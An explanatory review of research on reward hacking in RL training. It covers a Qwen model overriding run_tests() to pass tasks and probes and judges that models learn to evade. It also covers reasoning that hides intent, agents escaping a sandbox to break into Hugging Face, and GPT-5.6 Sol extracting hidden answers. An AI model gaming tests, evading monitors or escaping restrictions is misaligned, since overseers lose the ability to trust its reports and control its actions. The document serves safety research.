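In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, on 992 problems from LeetCode, a programming practice website. The grader scored each answer by calling a function named run_tests(), and the prompt mentioned this name. If the model's code defined its own run_tests(), that function replaced the real one, so the model could pass any problem by defining a run_tests() that did nothing.

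An answer earned 3 points for passing and 0.5 for being in the right format. Before training, Qwen hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. It found the loophole after about 80–100 training steps, and by step 200 it hacked 79% of the time on new problems. Some of its replacement functions did nothing, some printed the results without checking them, and some tested only the examples in the problem statement.

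In another 14% of cases, the model replaced the function but its solution was correct. The researchers didn't count these answers as hacks, since they would also have passed the real tests.

### Penalties against discarding

The researchers compared four kinds of detector:

- a perfect detector, which ran the real tests separately
- the same detector with some labels flipped at random, which lowered its accuracy to 90% or 70%
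- a probe that read the model's activations
- a judge, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, that read the answer.

For each detector, training either subtracted 3 points from flagged answers or left them out of the update. Each combination had three runs. A run counted as hacked if hacks outnumbered correct answers during training.

| Detector | Flagged answers penalised | Flagged answers discarded |
|---|---|---|
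| Perfect | about 0% hacks | 0.9% hacks |
| 90% accurate, random errors | 1 of 3 runs hacked, 15% hacks on average | less effective than the penalty |
| Probe | no runs hacked, 0% hacks | 1 of 3 runs hacked |
| Judge | some protection | 2 of 3 runs hacked |

The detectors' accuracy doesn't explain these results well. The probe was only 80% accurate during training, yet no run with the penalty contained more than three hacks among roughly 51,000 answers. The judge's accuracy fell to about 50%, but it still caught 85–95% of the hacks, so most of its mistakes were false alarms.

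Discarding hacks worked less well than penalising them, even when the detector was perfect. The filter removed every hack but kept correct answers that also replaced run_tests(), and these received full reward. Training therefore reinforced replacing the function, which resulted in a hack when the model couldn't solve the problem. Under the penalty, each hack also trained the model against replacing the function.

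An inaccurate filter also shrinks the batch of answers that the model learns from, so the hacks it misses make up a larger share. If 10 hacks get past the filter in a batch of 256, they are 4% of the original batch, but if the filter discards 200 other answers, they are 18% of what is left. In one run with the judge, the model's answers grew to over 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and the judge was much less accurate on long answers. It flagged nearly everything, and almost all the answers that got through were hacks.

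### A penalty that only cancelled the gain

A penalty of 3 points was weaker than it looks. A detected hack kept its 0.5 points for format, which is exactly what an honest wrong answer earns. Compared with failing honestly, the model therefore lost nothing by being caught, and P in the deterrence condition was 0. With the 90% accurate detector, a hack earned on average

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

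The researchers attributed one run's failure to this. They calculated that a penalty of 4 would have lowered the average to −0.1. Under the deterrence condition, any penalty above 3.33 would have made hacking worse than an honest wrong answer.

The weak penalty often worked anyway because honest attempts sometimes succeed. If the model solves a problem with probability p, and the detector wrongly flags 10% of honest answers, an honest attempt earns on average

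0.5 + 3p − 0.3

This also comes to 0.8 when p is 20%. Honest work earns more reward on problems that the model solves more often than that, and hacking earns more on harder ones. At the start of training, Qwen solved about 20% of the training problems, so the two earned almost the same reward. That may be why one run ended up hacking and the other two didn't.

The learning algorithm, GRPO, also makes the penalty more useful than discarding, because it scores answers relative to each other. If one of the 16 answers to a problem is correct and the other 15 are wrong answers or detected hacks, the average score is about 0.69. A detected hack scores 0.5, so training makes it less likely. But if all 16 answers score 0.5, none is above or below average and the model learns nothing from them. On problems that the model never solves, a detected hack therefore scores no lower than a wrong answer,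 and only an undetected hack gets full marks.

False alarms made the model worse at programming. GRPO scores the whole answer, so when the detector flags an honest solution, the penalty also applies to its good code. At equal detector accuracy, models trained with discarding solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems than those trained with penalties, with an uncertainty range of 0.3 to 4.3 points. With the perfect detector, both methods produced models that were slightly better at programming than those trained without any loophole, which surprised the researchers.

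Three runs per setting are too few to support firm conclusions. In most runs, the model either never hacked or ended up hacking 40–60% of the time. A method that fails in half of all runs would still have a one-in-eight chance of succeeding in all three.

### What happened with ten runs

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), a follow-up with ten runs per setting and twice as many training steps, had less encouraging results. The model hacked in most runs despite a penalty from a probe or a judge. Models trained with the judge were only slightly better at programming than before training, and those trained with the probe were slightly worse.

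Besides the number of runs, the two experiments differ in how specifically the detectors were tailored to the hack. In the first, the researchers trained the probe on hacks from the same coding environment, and their prompt for the judge listed "overwriting the evaluation function" among the tricks to look for. In the follow-up, they trained the ordinary probe on other kinds of data and gave the judge only a general description of reward hacking. The first experiment is therefore closer to a test of detecting a known hack, while the follow-up is closer to a test of detecting an unknown one. When the researchers again trained a probe on hacks from the environment, it suppressed hacking, but they tested it only on somewhat easier problems.

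A developer who knows about a hack can often just fix the environment, for example by loading the tests after the model's code. Detection matters most for hacks nobody anticipated, so the less encouraging results are probably more relevant.

The follow-up also tested whether random errors are safer than systematic ones. Detectors that made random errors and were 70% or 90% accurate did as well as, or better than, real detectors that were at least as accurate before training. This directly supports the earlier theoretical point that misses do less harm when the model can't influence them.

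### How the model got past the probe

Wong and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can evade a probe. In semantic evasion, the model writes a hack that the probe would have missed from the start. In representation evasion, the model's internal activations change so that the probe misses a hack it would previously have caught. To measure representation evasion, they ran the same answer through the original and trained models and compared the probe's scores, which range from 0 to 1. A lower score for the trained model means that its activations have moved away from the pattern the probe detects.

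The probe here read the model as it trained, whereas Cundy and Gleave's lie detector read a frozen copy, which rules out such drift. In all the penalised runs, the model first learned to hack through semantic evasion, and the drift came only after hacking had become common.

The penalty itself seems to cause at least some of the drift, although that order also allows another explanation. A model that earns rewards for hundreds of hacks might come to represent hacking as normal programming, without learning anything about the probe. Two other results count against this. When training discarded the flagged answers instead of penalising them, the activations didn't drift, even in runs where the model learned to hack. And with the probe trained on the environment's own hacks, the score drifted by 0.32 in new runs although hacking stayed suppressed.

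The same probe caused no drift when the researchers repeated the three runs that had supplied its training examples, with the same data in the same order. Such a probe is hardly practical, because developers would have to finish a training run that includes the hacks and then repeat it.

Judges read only text, so the model can evade them only by changing what it writes. With a judge, 29% of hacks came with a block of explanation after the code, compared with 5% without one. Printing labelled test results, which makes a fake test function look more thorough, rose from 5% to 21%. Each trick correlated only very weakly with the judge's errors, so neither explains much of the evasion on its own.

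More capable judges remained more effective during training. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B had similar accuracy before training, but models trained with GLM 5.1 as the judge solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before answering helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 less accurate.

### Stronger penalties and easier problems

The follow-up found that strengthening a weak penalty can create a new problem. With small or infrequent penalties, the model hacked anyway and didn't need to evade the probe. Larger and more frequent penalties suppressed hacking more often, but they also made a low probe score a large part of the reward. Under the harshest scheme, which doubled the penalty's weight and made it proportional to the probe's score, 40% of runs ended with a model that had learned to keep the probe's score low instead of solving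 the problems, and almost all of its answers were wrong.

Discarding avoids this pressure, so Wong and colleagues recommend it for probes. However, the model could still use hacks that the probe had missed from the start. Discarding brought no benefit with judges.

Making the problems easier reduced hacking with or without a detector. Without one, all runs hacked on the standard set, which the model could initially solve 20% of the time, but only 60% hacked on a set it could initially solve 49% of the time. By the formula above, an honest attempt with a 49% chance of success earns 1.67 points on average, about twice as much as a hack under a 90% accurate detector. However, easier problems are of limited use to a developer who wants the model to learn to solve hard ones.

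The researchers then applied these lessons to two tasks where the model gamed the reward without tampering. In one, it wrote biographies and earned points for detail, so it learned to invent facts. An ordinary judge made no difference, but combining a stronger judge, a lower alarm threshold and some easier problems reduced the hacking rate by 86 percentage points. A similarly improved probe reduced it by only 9 points. The probe had caught 68% of the hacks in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning.

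### The cost of automatic checks

None of these detectors needed a person to read the answers. In *Mitigating reward hacking through RL training interventions*, Wong puts the computing cost of the first set of experiments at $7,909, of which only $884 went on the judge. The probe needed more computing. A run with it took about 3.5 hours on five graphics processors instead of 3 hours on four, or 46% more processor time, although the researchers thought better engineering could reduce this a lot.

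Uesato and colleagues' complaint about resource-intensive checks therefore applies only weakly to these detectors, but the one about loopholes applies fully to the probe and the judge. The perfect detector avoided both problems only because the researchers knew exactly which function the model would replace.

### Hacking that spreads beyond the task

An undetected hack does more damage if it changes how the model behaves elsewhere. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), an Anthropic study, found that models that learned to hack their training tasks could become misaligned more generally. According to the summary in *Steering RL Training*, penalties based on a perfect detector reduced this broader misalignment in a large model.

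*A quick list of reward hacking interventions* raises the further worry that training which produces reward hacking may also produce models that manipulate their training in pursuit of long-term goals. It adds that such models might do poor work if people later rely on them for AI safety research. A detector that catches 90% of hacks might then prevent less than 90% of the harm, because the remaining hacks could still teach the model a general lesson.

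The Anthropic study also found that *inoculation prompting* reduced the spread. Developers tell the model during training that the hack is acceptable or even desirable, then remove this instruction afterwards, hoping the model learns to hack only when asked. The method needs no detector, but developers have to guess roughly what kind of hack to expect.

When Wong, Engels and Nanda tried it on their loophole in 2025, some models rarely hacked once the instruction was gone, while others hacked almost every time. The most protective prompt, which described the loophole explicitly, also hurt programming performance most. These results don't contradict the Anthropic study, which measured whether misbehaviour spread to other situations, not whether the model kept hacking the same task.

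*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* describes another method without a detector. It penalises changes in how the model predicts the words of the prompt, but not changes in its answers. On three tasks, the hacking rate stayed below 3%, while ordinary training led to rates of up to 100%. The method resembles the KL penalty in Cundy and Gleave's experiments, except that theirs applied to the answers. The model has no detector to evade, but three tasks are limited evidence that the method works.

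### Keeping the model's reasoning out of its grade

Developers who train against one detector can save another to check the result, but the second may also become less reliable. In three runs in the follow-up, the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, and that of three judges not used in training fell by 30–34%. The estimates are rough, but a second judge that reads the same text may not provide a very independent check.

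A better reserve would use evidence that training hasn't optimised against. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, and they sometimes state openly there that they intend to cheat. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., OpenAI, 2025) found that penalising flagged reasoning can teach the model to hide its intentions without stopping the hacking.

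According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends in its September 2026 guidelines tuning graders to penalise models for exploiting the training environment, but it doesn't want automated graders to see the chain of thought. A grader can thus punish a model for replacing a test function, but not for writing that it plans to. Separate monitors can still read the reasoning and alert people.

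Keeping a model's reasoning hidden from graders can be hard in practice. OpenAI has disclosed that graders accidentally saw the reasoning in some of the training for its recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences, including the evidence that the mistake did not make the models harder to monitor. Hiding the reasoning may not be enough to keep it informative. Drori and colleagues (2026), cited by Wong and colleagues, found that training on outputs alone can also make the reasoning less revealing.

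### Detectors that call a person

OpenAI also uses detectors that raise an alarm instead of changing the reward. It expanded them after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. Wong and colleagues mention reward hacking as one suggested explanation for the break-in.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a monitoring system that covers all of OpenAI's reinforcement learning runs for its most advanced models. Probes first look for suspicious patterns in the model's activations. Other models then review its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript to decide whether a person needs to step in.

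This arrangement uses a cheap detector to choose which cases get an expensive check, much as Cundy and Gleave used their probe. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the arrangement adds about 20% to the cost of running the models it monitors. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

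OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face incident through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their restricted environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. That was a fairly easy test, since OpenAI expanded the system in response to that incident. Better evidence comes from September 2026, when a model in training found a way onto the live internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Both accounts come from OpenAI, and neither shows how many incidents the system missed.

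An alarm does not directly reward the model for evading the detector. But staff presumably change the training environment in response to the alarms. If they kept only the versions that raised fewer alarms, they would also select for evasion, as with any test that designers use repeatedly. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it measures, during training and again before deployment, how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Such measurements could show whether the detectors are becoming less reliable, provided that the test cases include misbehaviour the model would try to conceal.

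### Counting detected cheats in an evaluation

Evaluators measuring what a finished model can do also have to choose between penalising and discarding detected hacks. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it put exploits into intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of hidden tests.

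METR reports a *50% time horizon*, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The result depended mostly on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard it | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

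METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It normally counts a cheat as a failure, but the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. Filtering out cheats during training can cause a similar loss. If the model cheats mostly on problems it can't solve, discarding the cheats removes much of what it could have learned from the hardest problems.

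Any cheating attempts that METR missed counted as successes under all three methods. METR found it reassuring that much of the misbehaviour was easy to see, and gave OpenAI credit for not training against the chain of thought. It would be more worried about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned only to avoid detection. METR says outsiders can't rule this out with ordinary tests before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.
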